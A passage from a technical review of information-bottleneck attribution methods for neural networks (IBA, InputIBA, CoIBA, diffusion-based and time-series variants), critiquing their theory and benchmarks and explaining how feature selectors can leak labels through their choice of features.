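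This gives up the theoretical guarantee. The upper bound on I(X;T) needs one reference distribution for all inputs, but here the reference contains the image being explained. If *g* is 1 everywhere, the computed bound is zero even when T shows the whole image. InputIBA's maps display the mask *m* and should not be read as bits. They also inherit omissions from the deep layer. If IBA drops one of two monkeys in step 1, step 2 fits an image without that monkey, and step 3 penalizes bringing it back.

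Minimising cross-entropy normally maximises only a lower bound on I(T;Y), the other half of the objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that it maximises I(T;Y) itself within a small neighbourhood of the input if every input there has the same label and T has the same distribution for all of them. They acknowledge that the assumption about T fails for adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to alter the output. A bigger problem is that a label that never varies within the neighbourhood has zero entropy, so I(T;Y) is zero for every T, including pure noise, and there is nothing to maximise. Cross-entropy is still a sensible loss because it rewards keeping the chosen output, but the theorem adds little support for it.

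The ImageNet results for VGG-16 are better evidence. The insertion and deletion tests used 2,000 images. The last column gives the effective heat ratio, a new measure of overlap with bounding boxes, for 1,000 images. It divides the total score inside the box by the number of pixels above a threshold, repeats this for a series of thresholds, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Unlike Schulz and colleagues' measure, it penalises faint scores outside the box. Extremal Perturbation searches for a smooth mask of fixed size that preserves the output. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the output among the pixels using rules from game theory.

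| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Effective heat ratio (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.710 | 0.045 | 0.476 |
| IBA | 0.713 | 0.090 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.421 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.529 | 0.132 | 0.421 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.430 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.358 | 0.210 | 0.155 |

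InputIBA halves IBA's deletion score but does no better on insertion. Its finer map seems to help find pixels whose removal lowers the output, while IBA's blurry patches are just as good at showing which pixels are enough for the prediction. Scattered black pixels are unlike anything in the network's training data, so they might lower the output by themselves and favour detailed maps in the deletion test. But DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients also produce detailed maps and do worst, so this can't be the whole explanation.

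In the sensitivity-n test, InputIBA had the highest correlation when more than about 100 pixels were missing. Its maps also changed quickly when the researchers randomised the network's weights. In remove-and-retrain on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation did slightly better than either bottleneck method. Smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap, as expected, since the test favours blurry maps.

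InputIBA also works on networks that have no spatial grid. IBA's hidden-layer scores failed on the film-review LSTM because they were high for nearly every word. This probably happened because an LSTM's activations at one word also carry information about earlier words. InputIBA, which masks the word vectors themselves, picked out relevant words. In the sensitivity test, InputIBA had a higher correlation than the other methods when less than half of the review was missing, and LIME also did well.

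The main disadvantages are time and complexity. One map for VGG-16 takes 24 seconds on a high-end graphics card of the period, and the user has to tune two bottlenecks and an adversarial model.

### Replacing mutual information with the signal-to-noise ratio

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, also add noise to the pixels, but they drop the reference distribution. Their method borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove Gaussian noise. Each pixel value x becomes

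T = √p x + √(1 − p) ε, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)),

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and *a* is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. At *a* = 0 the signal and the noise have equal weight, and as *a* falls the pixel disappears into the noise.

The connection with mutual information comes from a theorem that Guo, Shamai and Verdú published in 2005. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* notes that this was a decade before diffusion models appeared in machine learning. According to the theorem, as the signal-to-noise ratio γ rises, the mutual information between a signal and its noisy version, in nats, grows at a rate equal to half the smallest possible mean squared error in reconstructing the signal. Integrating this rate from γ = 0 gives the mutual information exactly, whatever the signal's distribution. For a Gaussian pixel with variance 1, the smallest error is 1/(1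 + γ), and the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + γ) bits. With IBA's masking formula, which scales the noise by 1 − *m*, γ would be *m*²/(1 − *m*)².

In practice the method has two stages. A neural network of a type called a U-Net learns to output a value of *a* for every pixel, by minimising

−log q(y|T) + β × (average of *a* over all pixels),

where q is the explained model's prediction. Another U-Net then learns to remove noise, and its errors turn the values of *a* into an attribution map.

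Chen, Li and colleagues state that minimising the signal-to-noise ratio is equivalent to minimising mutual information. This is reasonable for a single noise level, because a lower ratio always means less information, but the equivalence fails when the method has to divide the noise among many pixels. For example, if two independent Gaussian pixels with variance 1 both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the average of *a* is 0 and T carries 1 bit. Ratios of 100 and 0.01 give the same average, and so the same penalty, but T then carries 3.3 bits.

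The penalty also rewards adding noise to pixels that are already invisible. Lowering a ratio from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the loss as much as lowering it from 100 to 1, so *a* can keep falling in the background until training stops. This probably does little harm to the ranking of important pixels. But the first stage doesn't minimise mutual information in any exact sense, and an ordinary sparsity penalty on the pixels might work just as well.

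The second stage also departs from the theorem. The theorem requires adding up errors from a ratio of zero, where *a* is minus infinity, but the published formula starts at *a* = 0, where the ratio is 1. Starting there leaves out half a bit for a Gaussian pixel with variance 1 and makes the score negative for any pixel with a ratio below 1.

The paper lists reliance on gradients among the limitations of existing methods that it is meant to address. But its own algorithm trains the first U-Net by passing gradients back through the classifier, so users still need access to the model's internals.

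Chen, Li and colleagues ran a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that starts with an image of pure noise and restores the original colour values in order of their scores. They measured how many values VGG-16 needed to reach a threshold such as 90% confidence. It needed 2.5% of them with the diffusion method's ranking, 13.2% with InputIBA's, 16.5% with IBA's and 99.5% with that of Integrated Gradients.

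This is strong evidence of sufficiency, although the test closely resembles the method's own training, which also hides pixels in Gaussian noise and checks the output. IBA trains its mask at an intermediate layer instead. On a more conventional measure, the insertion score minus the deletion score, the method's lead over InputIBA is much smaller, at 0.854 against 0.841, and IBA scores 0.774. Zhang and colleagues' own figure for InputIBA on this measure is only 0.665, but they filled deleted pixels with black instead of noise, so the scores are not comparable between papers.

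Almost all of the top pixels fell inside the bounding boxes for all three bottleneck methods, so Chen, Li and colleagues used FSS-1000, a collection of images with exact object outlines. The share of top values inside the outline was 51.1% for the diffusion method, 48.8% for IBA and 46.8% for InputIBA. The diffusion method's maps look much sharper than IBA's, but by this measure they are only slightly better at finding the object.

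### One layer of a language model

Choosing which layer to add noise to is harder in a transformer. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers that initially stands for one word, part of a word or image patch. In every layer, self-attention adds information from other tokens to each token. After several layers, the token for "liked" may carry information about the whole sentence.

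In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to BERT, a 12-layer language model that they fine-tuned for each task. They kept most of Schulz and colleagues' settings. For most tasks, they placed the bottleneck after layer 9. They scored each token by adding up the estimated information that passed through the bottleneck in each dimension of the token's vector.

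To test the scores, they deleted the highest-scoring tokens and ran the original model without a bottleneck. The table shows how far the probability of the target class fell when they deleted the top 11% of tokens. In AG News, the model classifies news articles by topic. In MNLI and RTE, it classifies how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other.

| Method | IMDB | MNLI, familiar genres | MNLI, new genres | AG News | RTE |
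|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.229 | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.233 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| LIME | 0.038 | 0.244 | 0.260 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

IBA does best in four of the five columns, and its lead on IMDB and MNLI is large. On AG News it does worse than both other methods, though all the drops there are small, perhaps because a news article has many words that reveal its topic. RTE has only 277 examples, so the differences there may be noise.

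The comparison was somewhat unfair to the other methods. Limited memory restricted LIME to 100 altered copies of each text and Integrated Gradients to 10 steps, whereas Chen, Li and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with 200. Explaining 25,000 texts took about 10 hours with IBA, 13 with LIME and 2 with Integrated Gradients, so Integrated Gradients could have used more steps without taking longer than IBA.

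Jiang and colleagues also compared placing the bottleneck at each of BERT's 12 layers, using 1,000 IMDB reviews. In general, earlier layers gave better scores, but layers 8 and 9 did best, followed by layer 1. They suggest that layer 1 works because the tokens are still distinct there. For layers 8 and 9, they cite Xin and colleagues' finding that stopping BERT at either layer gives predictions not much worse than the full model's.

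Layer 9's success is a little surprising, because attention has mixed information between tokens many times by then. A high score at "liked" means that the later layers depend on what is stored at that position, which may have come from other words. The test removes words from the input and runs the full model, so the result suggests that positions still correspond to words fairly well on these tasks. But the comparison of layers used test reviews from IMDB, which is also one of the datasets in the main experiment. If Jiang and colleagues chose layer 9 because of that comparison, the IMDB result is somewhat too favourable.

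They also found that with β at one millionth or below, the maps performed about as well as maps made from the raw activations with no bottleneck. With so little compression, the mask stays almost fully open everywhere, so most of the variation in the scores comes from the size of the activations.

In these experiments, BERT only chose between a few labels. A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time, so an explanation needs either a separate mask for each token or one mask for the whole answer, and Jiang and colleagues tested neither. Post-hoc bottlenecks on generative models may still be rare. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) gives IBA and its extensions to BERT and vision transformers as examples, though the list may not be complete.

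### One mask for many layers

In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025), Hong, Kim and colleagues ran IBA at different layers of vision transformers and found no single best layer. The maps differed more the further apart the layers were. For a photograph of a person with a racket, an early layer's map highlighted the person and a later layer's map highlighted the racket. Each layer produced the best insertion and deletion scores for a roughly equal share of images.

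Chance could explain some of this spread, since even layers that are equally good on average would each score best on some images. Either way, nobody can tell in advance which layer will work best for a given image. Averaging IBA's maps over several layers improved the scores only for images that the model classified with high confidence, and it required running IBA once per layer.

Their method, CoIBA, puts a bottleneck in many layers at once and uses the same mask in all of them. This is possible because a standard vision transformer keeps one token for each image patch throughout the network. A 224-pixel-wide image with 16-pixel patches has 196 of them, so the mask has 196 values. At each targeted layer *l*,

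T_l = *m*R′_l + (1 − *m*)ε_l,

where R′_l is the activation that the network computes from the noisy output of the earlier layers, and ε_l is Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the clean activations at layer *l*. All the numbers in a token share one mask value because the same position in a token's list can mean different things in different layers.

In a model with 12 layers, CoIBA adds noise just before self-attention in layers 4 to 12. A standard vision transformer carries each token forward along a path that bypasses this step. A closed mask value therefore keeps a patch's information from reaching other tokens in the targeted layers, but it probably doesn't erase the patch's own token. The earlier layers have also already mixed information across patches. A score of zero means that the model can do without further communication from that position, but it may still need information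 from those pixels.

The natural penalty would add up the information that passes through every bottleneck, with a separate β for each layer. Hong and colleagues replace this with the first targeted layer alone, and minimise

−log q(y|T_L) + β × (information cost at the first targeted layer),

where T_L is the noisy activation at the last targeted layer. They justify this by claiming that the information at the first bottleneck is at least as large as the average over all of them:

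I(R₁;T₁) ≥ (1/L) [I(R₁;T₁) + I(T₁;T₂) + … + I(T_(L−1);T_L)].

The argument, given without proof, is that each round of noise leaves less mutual information than the round before. This isn't true in general. For example, with the 16 identical pixels from the clear sky, a mask of 0.5, and a layer that passes its input on unchanged, the first bottleneck lets through 2.0 bits about the pixels, and the next lets through 3.6 bits about the output of the first. The second figure is higher because I(T₁;T₂) also counts information about the noise that the first bottleneck added.

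In practice the gap may not matter. In this example the penalty computed at the first layer is 10.2 bits, more than either value. The mask is also shared, so closing a position at the first layer closes it at every layer. When Hong and colleagues summed over all layers, the maps did worse in insertion and deletion, so the results seem to justify the simplification even though the inequality can fail.

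The CoIBA paper compared its method with IBA at layer 6 and with five methods designed for transformers, using 6,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows four of the ten models, with all scores in percent. ViT-B and ViT-L are standard vision transformers with 12 and 24 layers, DeiT-B is a version of ViT-B trained differently, and Swin-B uses a grid that becomes coarser in later layers.

| Model | Deletion: best transformer method | Deletion: IBA | Deletion: CoIBA | Insertion: best transformer method | Insertion: IBA | Insertion: CoIBA |
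|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 15.84 | 17.23 | 13.01 | 60.37 | 59.06 | 62.58 |
| ViT-L | 18.99 | 20.88 | 15.40 | 57.38 | 54.85 | 61.14 |
| DeiT-B | 13.69 | 13.95 | 11.79 | 50.51 | 50.18 | 53.96 |
| Swin-B | 23.73 | 18.03 | 17.09 | 50.39 | 52.81 | 54.80 |

CoIBA has the best deletion and insertion scores for all ten models. It also has the best scores for all five models in ROAD, a removal test that fills in the missing pixels to keep the shape of the removed area from revealing the class. For ViT-B, the ROAD score with the least relevant pixels removed first is 73.68 for CoIBA and 68.80 for IBA. The advantage holds for images that are difficult for the model, including the photographs in ImageNet-A. On FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset with a known answer, CoIBA has the best overall score, though not the best on every component. Computing a map for ViT-B takes 0.062 seconds with CoIBA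 and 0.060 with IBA.

The results for overlap with bounding boxes are less consistent. On ViT-B, the effective heat ratio is 0.297 for IBA and 0.248 for CoIBA, while on DeiT-B CoIBA leads by 0.269 to 0.235. CoIBA's maps for ViT-B are therefore better than IBA's at predicting the effect of removing pixels but worse at outlining the object, and the removal tests are better evidence of faithfulness.

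CoIBA does not completely remove the choice of layer. The user now chooses where the bottlenecks start and where they end. Hong and colleagues selected these settings by experiment, using the same kinds of scores that they report. For confident predictions on ViT-B, the results are as follows:

| Targeted layers | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 27.88 | 62.34 |
| 4 to 8 | 19.18 | 74.24 |
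| 4 to 10 | 16.86 | 75.66 |
| 4 to 12 | 16.83 | 75.64 |
| 2 to 12 | 17.30 | 75.66 |
| 8 to 12 | 22.37 | 72.65 |

CoIBA performs worse when it covers too few layers, but the exact endpoints matter little once the range is wide. This makes it easier to set up than IBA, which requires the user to choose one layer.

CoIBA shares IBA's problem with wrong predictions. At β = 1, the setting in the main text, Hong and colleagues report that ViT-B gave the correct label for 98.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly and 88.8% of those it had got wrong. Removing evidence for other classes is often enough to correct a prediction. These corrections cannot come from unusual combinations of channels, as they might in IBA, because CoIBA has only 196 mask values and cannot treat channels differently.

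The model is sensitive to β. In the same experiment, the two figures fell to 15.2% and 13.4% at β = 10. One table in the supplement lists 10 as the chosen value, presumably by mistake.

### Bottlenecks from the start of training

All of these methods add noise to a model that was trained without it. Murphy argues that this raises doubts about faithfulness, because the explanation describes the model under conditions it was not optimised for. Moving the noise to another layer cannot fix this, and although training a new model with the bottleneck in place can, the explanation then applies to the new model rather than the original.

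Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, do this for tables of data. Their distributed bottleneck gives each column its own small network, which converts the value x_j into a noisy message T_j. A larger network then predicts the output from all the messages. The loss is

E[−log q(y|t₁, …, t_n)] + β Σ KL(p(t_j|x_j), s(t_j)).

The KL term for each column is an upper bound on how much information about that column reaches the model. Each column has its own bound because the noise is added before the columns are combined, and the larger network can still combine them in any way. Murphy and Bassett gradually raise β during a single training run until no information gets through, which produces a series of models that use fewer and fewer bits.

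One of their datasets records bicycle rentals along with 12 facts about the date, time and weather. With a total of 2 bits, the model used mostly the hour, and distinguished commuting times, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. It used a little information about the temperature and none about the season. With 4 bits, it also used whether the day was a working day and distinguished the morning commute from the evening one. It then predicted about as well as NAM, a type of model that adds up a separate effect for each input. By 16 bits, it used nearly all the information in the hour and distinguished winter from the warmer seasons.

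With more information available, the typical error fell to 38.0 rentals, compared with 99.9 for NAM and 36.2 for the best unrestricted model tested. Results on other datasets were mixed. The method had the best average score on a dataset for predicting deaths in intensive care. On another medical dataset it scored 80.2, behind four of the five alternatives, the best of which scored 82.8.

The bits show which distinctions the model can make, but not how it uses them. Murphy and Bassett warn that the results are easy to over-interpret, because knowing that the model separates weekdays from weekends doesn't reveal whether weekends raise or lower the prediction. A column may also be informative but receive few bits. If two columns carry the same information, such as measured and apparent temperature, sending both takes more bits than sending one, so training tends to favour one of them. The method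 describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset, whereas an attribution map explains one prediction.

Murphy applies the idea to communication inside a small vision transformer. The model has 12 layers, each with three attention heads, which are separate channels that pass information between tokens. Each of the 36 heads has its own bottleneck, and the loss penalizes every nat of information that a head adds to a patch's token. At one extreme, the heads transmit nothing, so the model processes each patch separately and averages the results. At the other extreme, the model works almost like an ordinary transformer.

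On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, a model without attention reached 69.2% accuracy and an ordinary one reached 78.2%. About one nat of communication for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and about one nat per patch added roughly two more. Most of the accuracy on this task therefore needs no communication between patches, and the first heads to become active are few enough to study individually. Even with β = 0, the models with bottlenecks scored up to about one percentage point below the ordinary transformer. Because they are different models, an ordinary transformer with the same accuracy might route its information differently.

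## Selections that give away the answer, 2021 to 2024

Training a model with its bottleneck in place removes the mismatch that concerns Murphy, but networks trained together can develop a private code. When a selector chooses the features, T carries information both in the values of the visible features and in which ones are visible. Because the selector receives the whole input before choosing, its choice alone can reveal the output.

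Suppose an input consists of three independent fair bits, and the model being explained outputs the third as "yes" or "no". The selector may show only one bit. It computes the output, then shows the first bit for "yes" and the second bit for "no". A predictor trained alongside it learns to infer the output from the position of the visible bit. The mutual information between the explanation and the output, I(T;Y), is then one bit, the maximum, although the model ignores both bits shown in the explanations.

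The exact compression term offers only partial protection:

| What the selector shows | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|
| The third bit | 1 | 1 |
| The first or second bit, depending on the output | 1 | 2 |
| One of two pixels that are always black, depending on the output | 1 | 1 |

The code in the second row scores worse than the right explanation because it also reveals the value of an irrelevant bit. A selector can avoid this, and tie with the right explanation, by choosing features that never vary, such as the always-black corner pixels of a handwritten digit. If the output depended on whether two bits differ, the right explanation would need 2 bits, while the black-pixel code would still need only 1. The exact objective would favor the code for every β between 0 and 1. Restricting T to the input's own features was supposed to prevent it from copying the output, but the selector can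 still encode the output in the mask.

### Classifying digits from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained L2X on MNIST digits with a limit of one pixel per image. Its reader classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all 784 pixels. The brightness of one pixel cannot identify ten digits that reliably, so the reader must have used the pixel's position.

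They also prove that the objective rewards this. If the label is a fixed function of the input and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature. The result applies to any method that trains the selector and the reader together and penalizes each additional feature.

A less obvious fault is that a selector can leave out features that determine which other features matter. Suppose a patient has chest pain. If the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to show, without showing the level itself. The model making the prediction can then infer whether the level was normal from which image it receives, so including the level would add a feature without improving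 the prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution leaves such features out, even though they matter for every patient.

Their remedy is to train the reader on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. Because these masks don't depend on the input, they can't encode the answer, and the reader has to learn what the feature values imply. With enough data and capacity, it learns the true probability of Y given any set of visible features, which is the condition Covert and colleagues set for reading the score as mutual information. EVAL-X uses this reader to test other methods' selections, and REAL-X uses it to train a new selector. The reader can train before or alongside the selector, with similar results, as long as it never trains on the selector's masks.

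The table gives each method's accuracy on MNIST, measured with its own reader and with EVAL-X. BASE-X is a control trained like REAL-X, except that its reader learns from the selector's masks.

| Method | Own reader | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most useful because it isolates the effect of the reader's training. L2X's 11.4% is about chance, but this figure may be slightly unfair to L2X because the EVAL-X reader is trained on images with about 392 visible pixels and almost never on images with only one.

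On 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own reader to 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

The troponin problem was tested on three synthetic datasets with 11 features, where the eleventh feature determined which of the others mattered. REAL-X selected that feature for every input in all three datasets, while L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE, probably because its predictor has to work with random selections.

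### Misleading an independent reader

A reader trained on random masks cannot learn a new code, but the selector can exploit associations the reader has already learned. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a selector can use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then show the reader only "terrible". That word isn't about the film, but it suggests a negative review more strongly, so the reader makes the right prediction.

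Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately used this weakness to defeat EVAL-X. They selected words by how strongly each was associated with the label they wanted to convey. EVAL-X failed to flag these selections at any length from 10 to 100 words. With direct access to the EVAL-X reader, they could select any single word that made it predict the desired label. Jethani and colleagues had expected codes based on a single feature to be easy to detect.

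### When a selection leaks nothing

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, give exact definitions. Let S be the set of visible features and x_S their values. A selector has label leakage if, for some selection,

p(y|x_S) ≠ p(y|x_S, the selector chose S).

It has feature leakage if the same is true of the hidden features:

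p(x_hidden|x_S) ≠ p(x_hidden|x_S, the selector chose S).

In the three-bit example, the value of the first bit alone leaves a 50% chance that the output is "yes", but knowing that the selector chose to show this bit makes "yes" certain.

A selector provably has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of choosing S depends only on the values in S. This follows from Bayes' rule, because if a hidden value affects the choice, the choice is evidence about that value.

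The condition is strict. For example, suppose each of the two features in the "either" model is present in half of all inputs. A selector could show the first feature if it is present and otherwise show only the second. This always determines the output with one visible feature, but showing only the second reveals that the first is absent. A selector without leakage can show the first feature and, if it is absent, the second as well, which takes 1.5 features on average.

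SUWR, the method that Oosterhuis and colleagues propose, builds every selection this way:

1. Start with all features hidden.
2. Give the selector only the features that are already visible. It outputs a probability of stopping and a probability for each feature it could show next.
3. Either stop or show another feature, according to these probabilities. Visible features stay visible.
4. Repeat until the selector stops or reaches a maximum number of steps, then predict the output from the visible features.

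The selector never receives hidden values, so they cannot influence its choice. The disadvantage is that the first choice has the same probabilities for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that if all combinations of feature values can occur, a selector that shows just one feature cannot adapt its choice to the input without leakage. A method that picks out the one decisive word in each review must therefore leak information if every combination of words is possible. L2X and VIBI choose all *k* features after processing the whole input, and nothing in their training prevents hidden values from influencing the choice.

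The first experiment used ten binary features and all 1,024 possible inputs. The features formed five pairs, and the label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. Because the problem was so small, Oosterhuis and colleagues could approximate the lowest error that any selector without leakage can achieve for a given number of visible features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a network for tabular data that selects features as it predicts) all achieved lower errors, so they must leak. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, though all five pairs affect it. SUWR came close to the limit but did not go below it.

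REAL-X's result makes sense if its selector chooses features that lead an independently trained predictor to the right answer. Training the predictor on random masks prevents it from learning a code based on the selector's choices, but the selector can still use the values of features it hides to decide which ones to show.

Avoiding leakage did not make predictions worse on new data. On one of the synthetic datasets with a deciding eleventh feature, SUWR's area under the ROC curve was 0.810, compared with 0.792 for the best competing selector and 0.818 for a network given exactly the right features. SUWR selected the deciding feature every time, but 20% of the features it selected were irrelevant. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit.

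They call SUWR's explanations faithful because its own predictor receives only the visible features. This reasoning does not apply when explaining an existing model. The model in the earlier example uses X₁ and ignores its duplicate, X₂. A selector that always shows X₂ has no leakage, since its choice never varies, and a predictor newly trained on X₂ predicts the model's output perfectly. But the explanation is wrong because the model does not use X₂.

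### Measuring the leak

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) call an explanation "encoding" if the choice of features gives information about the output beyond what the values of those features give. This matches the definition of label leakage but is more permissive about feature leakage, since a choice that depends only on irrelevant hidden features doesn't count as encoding.

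They measure encoding by the average conditional mutual information

I(E_S;Y|x_S),

where E_S is 1 if the selector chose S and 0 otherwise. This is zero if and only if the explanation does not encode. Their test, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts 20 times this quantity.

One experiment combined two animal photos with patches of color. The color determined which photo counted, and the label was whether that photo showed a dog. Higher scores in the table are better. For EVAL-X and STRIPE-X, −0.69 is the score for predicting the label with no information.

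| What the explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and the photo that counts | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The same photo every time | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the photo that counts | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The encoding explanation in the last row leaves out the color that determined which photo it shows. ROAR, which removes the selected features and retrains, scores it the same as the right explanation. Once the photo that predicts the label is removed, the remaining features don't predict it, so the color appears to add nothing. EVAL-X scores the right explanation highest but still ranks the encoding explanation above one that always shows the same photo. Only STRIPE-X ranks the encoding explanation last.

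When Puli and colleagues trained REAL-X to select one patch, it produced the encoding explanation for every image. The one-patch limit was partly responsible, since no selector could have shown both the color and the photo. A tight limit on length can therefore cause leakage by itself.

STRIPE-X relies on trained networks to estimate the probabilities, so if those estimates are poor, it can heavily penalize an explanation that encodes nothing. It also requires data on how the choice varies across many inputs, so it cannot test an explanation in isolation.

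### Hiding the mask from the reader

Another approach makes it harder for the reader to tell which features are hidden. Hidden features are usually replaced with zeros, and the pattern of zeros often reveals the mask. *Explainability as statistical inference* recommends multiple imputation, which fills the gaps with several random draws consistent with the visible features and averages the predictions. In the three-bit example, the reader then receives three fair random bits whether the selector showed the first or the second, so the selector's code no longer works.

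The paper reports that multiple imputation gives more reasonable selections, including on new datasets where the relevant features are known. But imputation needs a good model of the data, and it doesn't prevent a selector from choosing the word "terrible" for its usual meaning, because the visible word keeps that meaning however realistic the words around it are.

In *TimeX++*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study classifiers of time series, such as heartbeat recordings, and describe a trivial solution of the bottleneck objective that they call signaling. In their example, every value in a long series is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and one particular value determines the output. The selector leaves out that value and shows a 1 from somewhere else in the series for one output, or a −1 for the other. The visible value alone gives away the output, regardless of its position.

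For signaling, I(X;T) is at least 2 bits, because T reveals both the output and the value at an irrelevant position. They count it as about 1 bit, which would make signaling as good as the right explanation. Under the exact objective, the right explanation scores better for any positive β. Signaling scores better in harder cases, such as an output that depends on whether the product of three values is positive, where the right explanation takes 3 bits and signaling still takes about 2.

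TimeX++ replaces I(T;Y) with a comparison of the frozen classifier's outputs for the original series and the explanation, so there is no newly trained predictor that could learn to infer the label from which values are selected. But a series with most of its values hidden is unlike the classifier's training data, so another network, the conditioner, generates a more realistic series from the mask and the whole original series. This can leak information in another way, because the conditioner could copy the hidden values that determine the classifier's output. The output would then match the one for the original series whatever the mask showed.

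One term in the loss opposes this by penalizing the distance between the generated series and a version with noise in place of the hidden values. On heartbeat recordings, removing this term reduced the score for finding the relevant interval from 0.66 to 0.15. This drop would be expected if the conditioner had started to copy the hidden values, but Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

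The mask penalty doesn't help much either. It is meant to make masks short and definite, but the derivation reverses the sign of the entropy term. With the paper's Bernoulli prior of 0.5, the penalty is lowest when the selector keeps each value with probability 0.5.

Removal tests give better evidence for TimeX++ because they run the frozen classifier without the conditioner. Liu and colleagues replaced the top 10% of values with averages and measured the classifier's performance. On a dataset of boiler faults, performance fell to 0.39 with TimeX++, compared with 0.56 with its predecessor TimeX and 0.81 with random removal. On epilepsy recordings, an older method called Dynamask did better. The maps therefore seem to identify values that the classifier uses, even if the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

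Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, extend TimeX++ to counterfactual explanations, which alter a series until the classifier's output changes. A penalty discourages changes outside the mask. The counterfactuals add a useful check, since altering features that matter should be able to change the output. They say this causally verifies the selected features, which seems too strong, because changing the output by altering some features does not show that the original output depended on them more than on others.

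### Which bottleneck methods are exposed

The risk depends mainly on what reads T and whether it can adapt to the selector.

| Method | What reads T | How the selection could leak | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, INVASE | A network trained with the selector | Position of the visible features | Experiments |
| REAL-X | A network trained on random masks | Features chosen using hidden values | Experiments |
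| VIBI, rationale extraction, GSAT | A network trained with the selector | Position, limited by a KL term | Derived from the objective |
| TimeX++ | The explained model, after a trained conditioner | Hidden values copied by the conditioner | Derived; one consistent result |
| IBA | The explained model | A mask fitted to a chosen class | Derived; one consistent result |

VIBI should be better protected than L2X because its KL term limits how much the mask can reveal. The mask depends on the input and random noise, so

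I(*m*;Y) ≤ I(X;*m*) ≤ average KL.

The mask can reveal something about the output only if the average KL is above zero. With ten equally common digits, a mask that perfectly encodes the output needs only 3.3 bits of mutual information. At β = 0.1, the penalty on those bits is 0.33 bits, while the code can reduce the reader's loss by up to 3.3 bits. The KL that VIBI computes may be larger, up to 5.6 bits for each draw from 49 patches. With four draws, the penalty is still at most about 2.2 bits, so encoding the output can lower the total loss.

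The KL term penalizes a legitimate selection that varies between inputs just as much as one that encodes the answer. The bound applies to the random masks used in training, whereas users see the top *k* features without sampling. Small differences in the selector's probabilities can produce entirely different top features, so the displayed selection may reveal much more than the bound allows.

Neither Jethani and colleagues nor Oosterhuis and colleagues tested VIBI. L2X leaked in both studies, and VIBI with β = 0 is the same method, so a small β probably leaves much of the problem. Bang and colleagues' fidelity scores cannot show whether VIBI leaks, because they come from the trained reader, which could have learned a code. Chen and colleagues' post-hoc accuracy for L2X is more convincing because it comes from the explained model, which never trained with the selector and so could not have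 learned an arbitrary code. The selector could still have chosen words that the model already associated with the desired output.

IBA gives T directly to the frozen network, so a code works only if the network already responds to it. This rules out the black-pixel code but not every form of leakage. In the earlier photograph of a dog beside a cat, a mask fitted to "dog" can hide the cat. If the network names whichever animal is larger, someone who sees only the dog can't tell which animal is larger. The choice of mask still reveals the answer, because IBA fitted it to the class the network predicted.

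Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that an explanation computed for the true class can predict the label better than the full input does. This happened in IBA's original experiment, where ResNet-50 was right more often with a mask than without one because Schulz and colleagues had fitted the mask to the true class.

Using the network's top class as the target avoids leaking the true label, but *Don't be fooled* warns that the explanation may then leak the predicted class and omit evidence against it. IBA's Readout version is less exposed to this problem because its selector does not receive a target class. However, the selector can still infer the predicted class from the network's final-layer output before selecting what to show.

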